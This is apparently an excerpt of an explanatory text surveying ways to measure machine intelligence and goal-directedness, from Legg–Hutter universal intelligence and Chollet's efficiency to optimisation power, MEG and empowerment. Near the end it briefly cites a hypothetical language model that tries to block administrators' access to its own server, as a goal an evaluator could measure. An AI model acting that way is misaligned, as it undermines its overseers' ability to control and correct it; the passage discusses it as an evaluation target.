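Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists ten abilities drawn from psychology and neuroscience, including attention, learning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition. It recommends that evaluators use tasks kept out of training data, give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults, and report, for each ability, where the system falls in the distribution of their scores. The system is then compared with real people, who vary a good deal, instead of an imagined educated adult.

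Such a study would also produce the data needed to test for item bias, if the evaluators keep each person's answer to each item. They could then check whether scores on the items in an area correlate across models as they do across people, and drop or separate the items that don't fit this pattern.

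## Universal measures of intelligence

A system's place in a distribution of human scores shows only how it compares with people. An IQ score is also relative, because testers set the average at 100 and score each person relative to it. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for an absolute measure that would work for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. They thought a relative score would suit machines badly, since one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude and each new generation of machines shifts the average.

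Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 informal definitions of intelligence and reduced them to one idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

### Rewards in every possible world

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

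Legg and Hutter took the idea of reward from animal training. A trainer cannot explain a task to a dog in words, but can teach it with a treat at the right moment. Their test therefore needs no language, unlike almost every exam. They acknowledge the drawback that the agent has to work out what the task is as well as solve it, so a low score may come from failing at either.

One of their examples is a game with two coins. On each turn the agent guesses how many heads will come up and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, no heads a quarter of the time, and two heads a quarter of the time, so the best strategy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Chess, an exam or a job can also be set up as a series of actions and rewards.

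When agents are scored by total reward, their ranking can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 on every turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 on every turn. After 100 turns the first has 90 and the explorer has 36. After 1,000 turns the explorer leads by 936 to 900. To avoid choosing a time span, Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment determines how its rewards are spread over time.

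The measure itself is one line:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, described by how likely it is to take each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, described by how likely it is to send each observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1.
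- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, so 2^−K(μ) is its weight.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Legg and Hutter compare IBM's chess computer Deep Blue with a basic learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats it. Deep Blue scores below the learner because it gets a lot of reward in one complicated environment and almost none elsewhere. An agent that looks two turns ahead scores higher than both. In one test environment, an agent that considers only the next reward rests at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, instead of climbing for none and then collecting sixteen times as much on the way down.

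### The shortest program

E contains infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Ordinary intelligence tests also reward this preference. A candidate who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong because the rule is needlessly complicated.

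Earlier sections treated simplicity as something people feel, as when they prefer an ARC designer's rule to a strange one that also fits. Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, defines it without asking anybody. The complexity of a string of 0s and 1s, x, is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

Here p is a program, l(p) is its length in bits, and U is the reference machine, the universal computer that runs it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A string of a trillion random digits usually has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string itself can print it. The complexity of an environment is, in effect, the length of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight, so an environment of complexity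 10 has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one of complexity 20 about one in a million.

A complex environment isn't necessarily difficult. Legg and Hutter imagine one that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They suggest that a problem is difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. This definition of difficulty doesn't depend on how people or models perform, but it relies on a quantity that, like K, nobody can calculate in general.

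To find the shortest program that prints a string, one would have to run every shorter program and see what it prints. Some programs never stop running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the incomputability of universal intelligence to this halting problem. An evaluator who finds a 50-bit program that prints the string knows that the string's complexity is at most 50 bits, but may never know whether a shorter program exists.

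AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because it would have to compute K as well.

### Tests that people can run

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado had already found a way around the problem in 1998. Their C-test asks the candidate to continue sequences of letters, and it replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a version by the computer scientist Leonid Levin that counts a program's running time as well as its length. A program that runs for too long can no longer be the simplest, so the search for the simplest one eventually ends. Legg and Hutter give these examples:

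| Complexity | Sequence | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j, … | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, … | d |

The middle item alternates between two sequences, one going backwards through a, z, y, x and the other going forwards in steps of two. The designers kept only items whose simplest answer was much simpler than any rival, so the marking depends less on the reference machine. When people took the test, the results looked reasonable.

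The C-test assigns a difficulty to each item before anyone has tried it, which neither METR's timings nor Epoch's index can do, but it still assumes that the candidate knows the order of the alphabet. Legg and Hutter object instead that the candidate never has to try an action to find out what happens, because they regard exploration as an important part of intelligence.

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposes an "anytime" test in which the candidate interacts with environments whose complexity the examiner adjusts to the candidate's level. The examiner can stop at any point, but the score is more reliable the longer the test runs. The test is meant to suit very slow and very fast candidates, and even extraterrestrial ones.

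Another solution is to sample environments at random. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generate the program that defines each environment by choosing random bits until the program is complete. A particular 10-bit program then comes up about once in a thousand attempts, and a 20-bit program about once in a million. Short programs therefore turn up more often, in the proportions the measure requires, so the evaluator can take a plain average of the agent's rewards without calculating K.

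They chose BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, as their reference machine and added a ninth symbol that produces a random value. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond. The first bit of each program determined whether the rewards were reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

Legg and Veness tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In runs of 100,000 turns, the scores followed the order they had expected, from the random agent at the bottom to MC-AIXI, a workable approximation to AIXI, at the top. In shorter runs MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly. The ranking held after several small changes to the machine, such as a larger set of symbols.

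This is encouraging, but it only shows that the test matches its designers' judgment of six programs they already understood. Legg and Veness say that no experiment can prove that a test of intelligence is correct. When they looked at some of the sampled environments, they could not understand many of those with programs of around 30 symbols. They could still count an agent's rewards in those environments, but they could not have said what it was good at.

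### People against a simple learner

In 2007, Legg and Hutter thought people might not score far above some machine learning algorithms on a universal test, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. They added that the only way to find out was by experiment.

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues built a working version of a recently proposed general intelligence test, with an interface that people could use, and gave it to both people and Q-learning, a standard learning program. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of how much reward will follow each action in each situation, and adjusts an estimate after every move.

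In the experiments, as Legg and Veness describe them, each environment had three, six or nine states. The actions that led from one state to another were set at random, and the locations of reward and punishment moved through the states along a fixed path, also chosen at random. The experimenters estimated each environment's complexity by compressing its description with the file compressor gzip and measuring the size of the result. People scored no better than Q-learning in these environments.

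Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that the results raised many questions, including whether a universal distribution of environments is the right one to use. They did not conclude that people are only as intelligent as an algorithm that fills in a small table of numbers. Legg and Veness suspect that the worlds' random structure suited an algorithm better than a person. A person's experience of objects, language and other people doesn't help in such worlds, and an algorithm can quickly fill in a table for nine states.

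The people may also have had to cope with an unfamiliar screen, while the program received each state as a simple label. This would be an auxiliary factor like the one that hindered the elephant with the sticks. An experimenter could test for it by first letting people practice with the interface in other worlds.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence against Legg and Hutter's formula, especially as its worlds do not cover everything a computer could simulate. Legg and Veness consider this restriction a significant departure from the original measure. But the experiment does show why any universal test is hard to check. If people score badly, a supporter of the test can accept the result as an uncomfortable truth, while a critic can say that the test does not measure intelligence. To choose between them, evaluators would need evidence from outside the test, and most of what anyone knows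 about intelligence comes from people.

### Which computer?

The choice of reference machine U in the definition of K brings the examiner's preferences back into the test. On a machine with built-in commands for moving around a grid, for example, a short program can describe a maze, but a card game needs a longer one. On a machine with built-in commands for shuffling and dealing, the card game has the shorter program.

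Suppose the maze has complexity 1 on the grid machine and 3 on the card machine, and the card game has the reverse. (Real complexities would be far larger.) A complexity of 1 gives a weight of 1/2, and a complexity of 3 gives 1/8. Suppose also that three agents do equally well everywhere else, so only these two environments can separate them.

| Agent | Reward in maze | Reward in card game | Score, grid machine | Score, card machine |
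|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze specialist | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| Card specialist | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| All-rounder | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.563 | 0.563 |

The maze specialist is four times as intelligent as the card specialist when measured with the grid machine, and a quarter as intelligent when measured with the card machine, though neither agent has changed. The exam with ten letter questions and two Latin ones had the same problem, but its candidates could at least see the mix of questions.

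The all-rounder keeps its score and comes top on both machines, but only because it is good at both games. With a reward of 0.7 in each, it would score 0.438 and lose to whichever specialist the machine favoured. This fits Legg and Hutter's expectation that the choice between simple reference machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents that cope with many environments. They concede that changing the machine can alter the relative scores of other agents.

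They also cite a well-known theorem that seems to limit how much the choice of machine matters. Any universal machine can imitate any other given a translator program, so changing the machine lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the translator. That extra length hardly matters for very long strings, but the measure halves the weight for each extra bit. Two bits changed the weights fourfold in the example, and a 100-bit translator could change them by a factor of up to about 10³⁰.

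Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action determines all its future rewards. If the agent takes the action AIXI would take, it receives no reward from then on, and if it takes any other action, it receives the maximum reward forever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99% of the total weight. Under this machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, although it is the most intelligent agent possible under the machine used to define it, and any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99.

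The choice of reference machine, which sets how much weight each environment gets in Legg–Hutter intelligence, can give almost any agent a score close to the maximum. Suppose an agent's policy is to do nothing, and the machine gives half the weight to an environment where any departure from that policy ends all reward for good. Doing nothing can then score as close to the maximum as one likes. An AIXI agent that starts with those weights will also do nothing, as long as it expects even a little reward from doing so. Because it never tries anything else, it never finds out whether acting would really end the reward. Leike and Hutter call these weights a dogmatic prior and conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective.

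Nobody would choose these machines in good faith, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but no one has a satisfactory account of which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to develop one from how easily universal machines simulate each other. He hoped this process would settle on a stable set of probabilities, but he proved that no such set exists. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine, but this still requires choosing the standard machine.

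Requiring short translators would not exclude all the bad machines either. Leike and Hutter estimate that the dogmatic machine needs at most seven extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary one, if the agent is to follow the favoured policy whenever it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward. In the other direction, most of the translator's length comes from describing the ordinary machine and the favoured policy, and a policy of doing nothing has a very short description.

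In practice the results probably depend on the machine less than these proofs suggest. Legg and Veness chose a simple language, and their first attempt gave a sensible ranking. But they only tried small changes to that language, and they say that other machines need testing. They note that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. They also suggest a complex machine modelled on the real world, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics. Such a machine would make the score more useful to people because it would put back much of what they know about their surroundings.

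*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats Legg and Hutter's measure as one member of a large family, in which any set of non-negative weights on environments defines a weighted intelligence measure. By that definition, an ordinary exam could also be a member, with most of its weights set to zero. Universal measures cover far more environments than an exam, but their designers still have to choose the weights.

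### Why the weights cannot be equal

An evaluator cannot easily avoid choosing how to weight environments by treating them all alike. Sharing weight equally among infinitely many environments is difficult. Even for finite sets, the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, shows that every method does as well as every other when results are averaged equally over all possible problems.

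In a small example, the task is to predict the third digit of a binary sequence after seeing the first two. Every rule is right for exactly half of the eight possible sequences, because each pair of opening digits is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another. A rule that always repeats the second digit is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and a rule that always predicts the opposite is right for the other four.

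Bruce Edmonds argued that the no free lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because they do not weight environments equally. For example, suppose the three-bit strings 000 and 111 each have a weight of 1/4 because they are simple, and the other six each have a weight of 1/12. A predictor that repeats the previous bit then scores 2/3, and one that predicts the opposite bit scores 1/3.

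Their reply is correct, but it shows how much the measure relies on the weights. If the weights were equal, no agent would count as more intelligent than any other, and the weights depend on the reference machine. So a universal measure can rank agents only after somebody has chosen that machine.

### Chollet's case for a human scope

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet argues that because intelligence is relative, it should be measured by a human standard. He first observes that developers can make a system very good at almost any single task, as Deep Blue was at chess, by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. The system's skill then reflects how much its developers put in and is little evidence of its ability to learn something else.

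Chollet concludes that intelligence lies in how efficiently a system converts what it starts with and what it experiences into skill at tasks it has not met before. A measure therefore has to account for the system's priors (the knowledge built into it), its experience, and how far the task requires it to go beyond both. His full formula averages over many tasks and has several weights, but its core is a ratio:

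efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems learn a new game to the same standard, so they would score equally on a test of skill. The game's difficulty is 100 for both. Both start with 200 units of relevant knowledge, but the first needs 800 units of practice and the second needs 300, so their efficiencies are 0.1 and 0.2 respectively.

He then argues that efficiency has no meaning until someone specifies the range of tasks, which he calls the scope. A system can learn quickly in one scope and slowly in another. Evaluators can therefore compare two systems only within a scope both share, and only if they start with similar priors. His last premise, mentioned in the first section, is that researchers can at present meaningfully assess only the human scope.

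Legg and Hutter reject including efficiency in the definition of intelligence. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. They also don't mind if an agent looks up its answers in an enormous table, provided it does well in a wide range of environments. The table would score very badly on Chollet's measure, because nearly all of its skill was there at the start.

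The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The rat saves on brain tissue, while Chollet is concerned with information. Legg and Hutter's measure also gives higher scores to agents that learn from little data, because a slow learner misses rewards while it is learning. No table could cover every environment, so any real table would contain only the answers its builders had anticipated. An evaluator could use Chollet's ratio to detect this limitation before testing the table on a question it couldn't answer.

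People who apply Chollet's definition of intelligence sometimes confuse efficiency in learning with efficiency in running. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* cites as support for the definition the finding that ARC systems of similar accuracy differ in efficiency by more than three orders of magnitude. That finding compares what the systems cost to run, and a system that is cheap to run may have needed far more training than an expensive one.

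Chollet's ratio is also hard to calculate for a language model, because nobody knows how much of its training text counts as experience relevant to a new puzzle. ARC avoids the calculation by using new puzzles and assuming that all candidates have the same basic knowledge, an assumption that fits people better than models. His formal definition uses algorithmic information theory, which includes Kolmogorov complexity, so it has the same problems with computability and reference machines, and in practice he relies on a set of puzzles, as any exam designer does.

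Critics have also questioned whether intelligence is only learning efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, praises the definition but questions whether so broad a concept can be reduced to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure skill at those puzzles rather than intelligence. Chollet himself had left open the question of ARC's validity.

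Chollet's last premise, that only the human scope can be meaningfully assessed, depends heavily on the word "meaningfully". Legg and Veness assessed agents in worlds they could not understand. They could count the rewards and repeat the results, but they judged the test a success because its ranking matched their own opinion of the agents. With agents nobody understood, they would have had no such check. Chollet's premise is therefore stronger as a claim about interpreting scores than about obtaining them.

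### Are people general?

Chollet treats human intelligence as one kind among many, adapted to a limited range of tasks. In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, publicly dismissed the idea of general intelligence and argued that human intelligence is specialised. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he described brains as extremely general, because they and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

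In a 2026 paper, LeCun and his colleagues propose replacing the goal of artificial general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, they write that even under ideal conditions the human brain covers only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems. They think people feel general because they cannot perceive what they are missing.

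Arithmetic supports the claim about the fraction. An eight-by-eight grid of black or white squares has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, or about 18 billion billion. An arbitrary rule that assigns yes or no to every pattern needs a separate answer for each one. That is more than ten thousand times as many answers as a human brain has connections, even on a high estimate of a million billion connections. So a brain could not store the great majority of possible rules, even for a grid this small.

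However, almost all of those rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody would have a reason to learn. Rules such as "more black squares than white" are rare. The fraction is tiny because it counts every problem equally, the same assumption that makes all methods equal in the no-free-lunch theorem. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, the patternless rules would count for almost nothing, and a person who could learn most of the simple rules would cover a large part of the total. Whether people are general or specialised depends on the weights, so either label means little without a named distribution of problems.

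Hassabis's argument has the opposite weakness. If being general only requires the ability to compute anything with unlimited time and memory, an old home computer with an endless supply of disks qualifies as general. People who call a person more general than a home computer usually mean that the person can learn many different things in a reasonable time. Experimenters could test that claim by teaching people tasks that are less and less like ordinary life and recording how fast they learn. The 2011 experiment, a small example of such a test, suggests that people lose much of their advantage when a task has no familiar structure.

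### Generality instead of intelligence

Dhar and colleagues, whose measure of how evenly a system succeeds across levels of difficulty came up in the previous section, propose that evaluators stop trying to measure intelligence and measure generality. They separate three assumptions that often come together. Generality is the aim of doing well across many tasks. Stability is the belief that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability. Realism is the belief that a real trait called intelligence explains the results. They argue that evaluators need only generality, which they define as a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks:

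E(M) = average of f(t), for tasks t drawn from Q

Here M is the model, f(t) is its score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is the probability distribution over tasks.

They illustrate the point with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One designs for all three games and succeeds. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and builds a robot that fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" behind all the games and cannot find one that meets their conflicting demands. Because the outcome is invented, the example shows only that someone can aim for breadth without the other two assumptions, not that no shared ability exists.

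Dhar and colleagues' stronger argument against realism is that scores on different tasks can be correlated without a single underlying cause, because the tasks may need some of the same skills. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this argument against Charles Spearman's theory of general intelligence in 1916. Dhar and colleagues apply Occam's razor and leave intelligence out of their explanation, since the overlap between tasks is enough to explain the correlations.

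Models with higher ARC scores do not necessarily do better on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. This is some evidence that an intelligence test does not predict usefulness, but it is limited because voters may prefer an answer for its tone or length, and a model can be better at discovering rules without writing more pleasant answers.

Averaging also makes the estimate more precise. If an evaluator draws n tasks independently from Q, the error falls by a factor of about √n, so 100 tasks give an estimate ten times as precise as one. In their proof, Dhar and colleagues treat extra questions within a task as equivalent to extra tasks, which would be true only if the model were equally good at every task. An evaluator would learn little about whether a model can translate Latin by asking it a thousand more chemistry questions. Real benchmarks are also rarely random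 samples, since their designers choose tasks that are interesting, available or easy to mark.

Most importantly, somebody has to choose Q. If Q makes the maze four times as likely as the card game, the maze specialist counts as more general than the card specialist, and reversing the odds reverses the ranking. Legg and Hutter's formula is also a weighted sum of performance, but the reference machine determines the weights instead of Q. The advantage of Dhar and colleagues' measure is that Q is stated openly, so other people can dispute it, whereas few readers of a universal score would think to ask which reference machine it uses.

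An evaluator with a particular use in mind can also estimate Q from evidence. A hospital that wants a model to handle its correspondence can sample last year's letters and measure the share of each type, such as referrals, complaints and test results. The resulting score wouldn't help compare the model with an octopus, but the hospital could explain exactly where the weights came from.

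## Measures that need no answer key

A hospital can find the tasks that matter to it by sampling last year's letters, but someone still has to judge the model's replies. That gets difficult when a system knows more than the people judging it, or pursues goals they have never thought of. Researchers have therefore looked for measures that work without a list of right answers. Some infer a system's goals from its behaviour, some score how well it predicts, and others check its answers for contradictions.

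A thermostat is a useful test case for any measure of goals. It reliably keeps a room near 20 degrees by turning a heater on and off, but few people would say that it wants anything. The opposite test case is a system that pursues a goal its observer has not considered. A measure that depends on human guesses about goals should have trouble with it.

### Optimisation power

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky measures a system by how small a target it hits. The evaluator lists every possible outcome, ranks them by the system's own preferences, and counts how many are at least as good as the one that happened:

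bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the system gets its favourite, it scores 10 bits. It would score 6.7 bits for its tenth favourite and 1 bit for an outcome in the middle of its ranking, so a system rarely scores high by luck alone.

Suppose a room without a thermostat is equally likely to end up in any of 32 one-degree bands. A thermostat that keeps it in the right band scores 5 bits. If the climate is mild and the room would be in that band half the time anyway, the same thermostat scores 1 bit. The score therefore depends on what the evaluator thinks would have happened without the system.

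The measure also doesn't account for how the system found its target. A machine that opens a lock by trying all 1,024 combinations scores the same 10 bits as one that works out the right combination from a clue. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly pointed out that climbing to the highest place in a landscape is much easier if there is only one hill. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains and did not equate it with these bits.

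The formula requires knowing the system's preferences, which Yudkowsky recognized as a difficulty. If someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking string, an observer needs some way to know whether a mind wanted exactly that string. If one did, it exerted 30 bits of optimization power. An observer who can choose the preferences after seeing the string can find 30 bits in any string.

Yudkowsky's answer is to treat a goal as part of a message describing what the system does. Assuming a goal is worthwhile only if it shortens the rest of the message by more bits than it takes to state the goal. Suppose a coin produces a string that takes 30 bits to describe. Stating that a mind wanted this string also takes 30 bits, so nothing is gained. If the coin then produced the same string again, the 30-bit goal would explain 60 bits. Even then, Yudkowsky would not assume a mind if a simpler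 mechanical description did as well, as it would for a coin that always lands heads.

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a probability. They built on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people explain some things by their mechanism and others by their beliefs and desires. A device, in their terms, is a system best described by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent is one best described by the goal it pursues. The observer starts by thinking the two equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule:

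P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid that contained four coloured balloons. Each balloon was a possible goal. The possible devices were about 10¹⁴ sets of reflexes, each giving a move for every combination of the last move and whatever was in front of the triangle. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of explanation gave to the triangle's path, so lower means a better fit.

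| What the triangle did | Misfit as device | Misfit as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A gap of 6.85, as in the magenta case, makes the agent explanation about 940 times as probable as the other. The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is also attributed to an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and reflexes explain the route even less well.

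The thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The go-playing network inside AlphaGo only reacts to the board in front of it, but describing those reactions takes an enormous list of numbers, and "it wants to win at go" is far shorter.

The method does less well with a goal that isn't on the list. In one run the triangle set off for one balloon and changed to another on the way. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for changes of mind, the misfit was 30.3 for the agent description and 64.5 for the device description. When they didn't, the agent figure for the same path rose to 92.1, and the triangle would have counted as a device. The method would presumably have had the same trouble with a triangle trying to stay as far as possible from all four balloons, since that goal wasn't on the list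 either.

Orseau and colleagues suggest that an evaluator could list every goal a computer can express and give more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The weights would again depend on the choice of reference machine. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call their definition of agency relative and the probability subjective.

### The mouse that went left

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the same idea of Dennett's but compare the goal with pure chance instead of with a set of reflexes. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, on the left or the right with equal probability. To model a mouse that wants cheese, they assume that it gets the cheese a certain share of the time and is otherwise as random as possible. They adjust that share until the model predicts the real mouse as well as it can.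 The score, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, is how much better this model predicts than a coin toss:

MEG = average of [ln P(action under the model) − ln (1 / number of possible actions)]

For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the model's average is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that wanders at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the most possible for a single choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure reflects how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues note that an evaluator could put a minus sign in front of the score in such cases.

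The thermostat also gets 0.69 for each decision, the same as the perfect mouse, because it always makes the choice that brings the room closer to 20 degrees. Orseau's method rated the thermostat borderline because a reflex explained its behavior equally well, but MacDermott's method does not compare it with a reflex.

Now suppose the left end of the corridor is warmer, and the mouse always goes left because it likes warmth. It reaches the cheese half the time, so an evaluator who records only the cheese gives it a score of 0, while one who records the temperature gives it 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues describe this weakness and treat their score as evidence about a chosen set of variables, so a low score does not show that a system has no goals. Their method can search through every possible preference over those variables, but the evaluator has to choose them. Including every variable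 does not help, because any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score when measured against its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model against the text it writes would not be very insightful.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A mouse in a corridor with cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and its behavior there can't show which. In a maze without cheese, every path is equally good, so a mouse that is searching hard gets the same score as one that doesn't care. When two mice compete for the same cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, and the calculation needed for the score grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

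Most of these examples show that behaviour in one setting is weak evidence about goals, which MacDermott and colleagues already accept. An experimenter can often improve the evidence by changing the setting, for example by swapping the cheese for bread. But there is always another distinction to test, which the experimenter has to think of first. The measure is most useful when the evaluator has a particular goal in mind. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a language model that tries to block administrators' access to the server it runs on. An evaluator worried about that can name the variable and measure it.

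A score can also be low because a system is bad at getting what it wants. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that applies the old distinction between competence and performance to wanting, and tries to separate a lack of ability from a lack of desire. The researchers estimate a system's abilities in controlled settings, calculate the best it could do with them, and compare that with what it does.

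### Counting options instead of goals

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv avoided the question of goals altogether. In 2005 they proposed a quantity called empowerment, which is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could pass on to its own later sensor readings:

empowerment = max I(actions; later sensor readings), over all ways of choosing actions

I is the information, in bits, that one quantity carries about another. If each action has a certain result, the formula reduces to log₂ of the number of different results the agent could bring about and notice. A robot that can step in four directions or stay put has five possible results on an open floor, which is 2.3 bits. In a corner it has three, or 1.6 bits. In a locked box it has one, or 0 bits.

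The mouse that likes warmth has the same empowerment as the one that likes cheese, so an observer can measure empowerment correctly without knowing the goal, but can't learn the goal from it. A thermostat that can make a room noticeably warmer or cooler has 1 bit of empowerment, even if it uses its switch at random. The evaluator also has to decide how many steps ahead to look and which sensors count. An elephant whose calls bring a distant herd to a tree has much more influence than someone would calculate from where it can walk in a minute.

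Goals that observers don't think to look for are common in biology. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) apply William James's view of intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means to living tissue. In a newt's kidney, eight to ten cells normally join to form the wall of a small tube. When experimenters made the cells larger, fewer of them formed the same tube, and when the cells were enormous, a single cell bent around itself to form it. An observer who looks for goals only in how the newt moves would miss this. Pezzulo and Levin also describe flatworms whose heads disintegrate in a barium solution and then grow back able to live in it. The new heads adapt by changing the activity of a handful of genes out of tens of thousands.

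Robert Chis-Ciure and Michael Levin measure such feats by search efficiency, the base-10 logarithm of the effort of a blind search divided by the effort of the organism's own search. A score of 3 means that the organism needed a thousandth of the effort. The result depends heavily on what counts as a blind search. To take invented numbers, suppose a worm has to find the right 5 genes out of 20,000 and manages it in 1,000 trials. If a blind search has to try whole sets of five, there are about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ of them, and the efficiency is about 16. But if each right gene helps a little by itself, a blind search could test the genes one at a time in 20,000 trials, and the efficiency falls to 1.3. A biologist with real numbers would also have to choose which blind search to compare against, after deciding that surviving barium was the problem the worm was solving.

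### Prediction and compression

Yudkowsky and MacDermott both judge a proposed goal by how well it predicts behaviour. An evaluator can also score a system's predictions directly. No one has to write the answers, because the evaluator can check each prediction against the next word or measurement.

The better a model predicts data, the more it can compress it. Arithmetic coding, a standard method, stores an item in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the predictor gave the item beforehand. If one model gives the next word of a text a probability of 1/2 and another gives it 1/16, storing the word takes 1 bit with the first model and 4 bits with the second. If that difference held for a whole book of 100,000 words, the book would take 100,000 bits with the first model and 400,000 with the second. The saving measures how much more of the text's regularity the first model has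 learnt.

A model could compress a book unfairly well if the book were already stored inside it. Marcus Hutter, who helped devise the universal measure of intelligence, runs a compression contest that accounts for this by counting the size of the program as well as the compressed file. This rule is strict for large models, since one that takes up 8 billion bits and saves 3 bits a word must compress about 2.7 billion words to make up for its own size.

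Hutter's contest uses a file taken from English Wikipedia, so its score is partly a measure of how much a system knows about people. Predicting human writing well takes a lot of knowledge about the world, since knowing about tides helps in predicting a tide table. It also takes knowledge of people, including their mistakes. If pupils often write that 7 × 8 is 54, the best predictor of their homework gives 54 a high probability. A system with perfect arithmetic and no idea of how children go wrong would do worse. A mind that had never met any people would do badly on this test, whatever else it could do.

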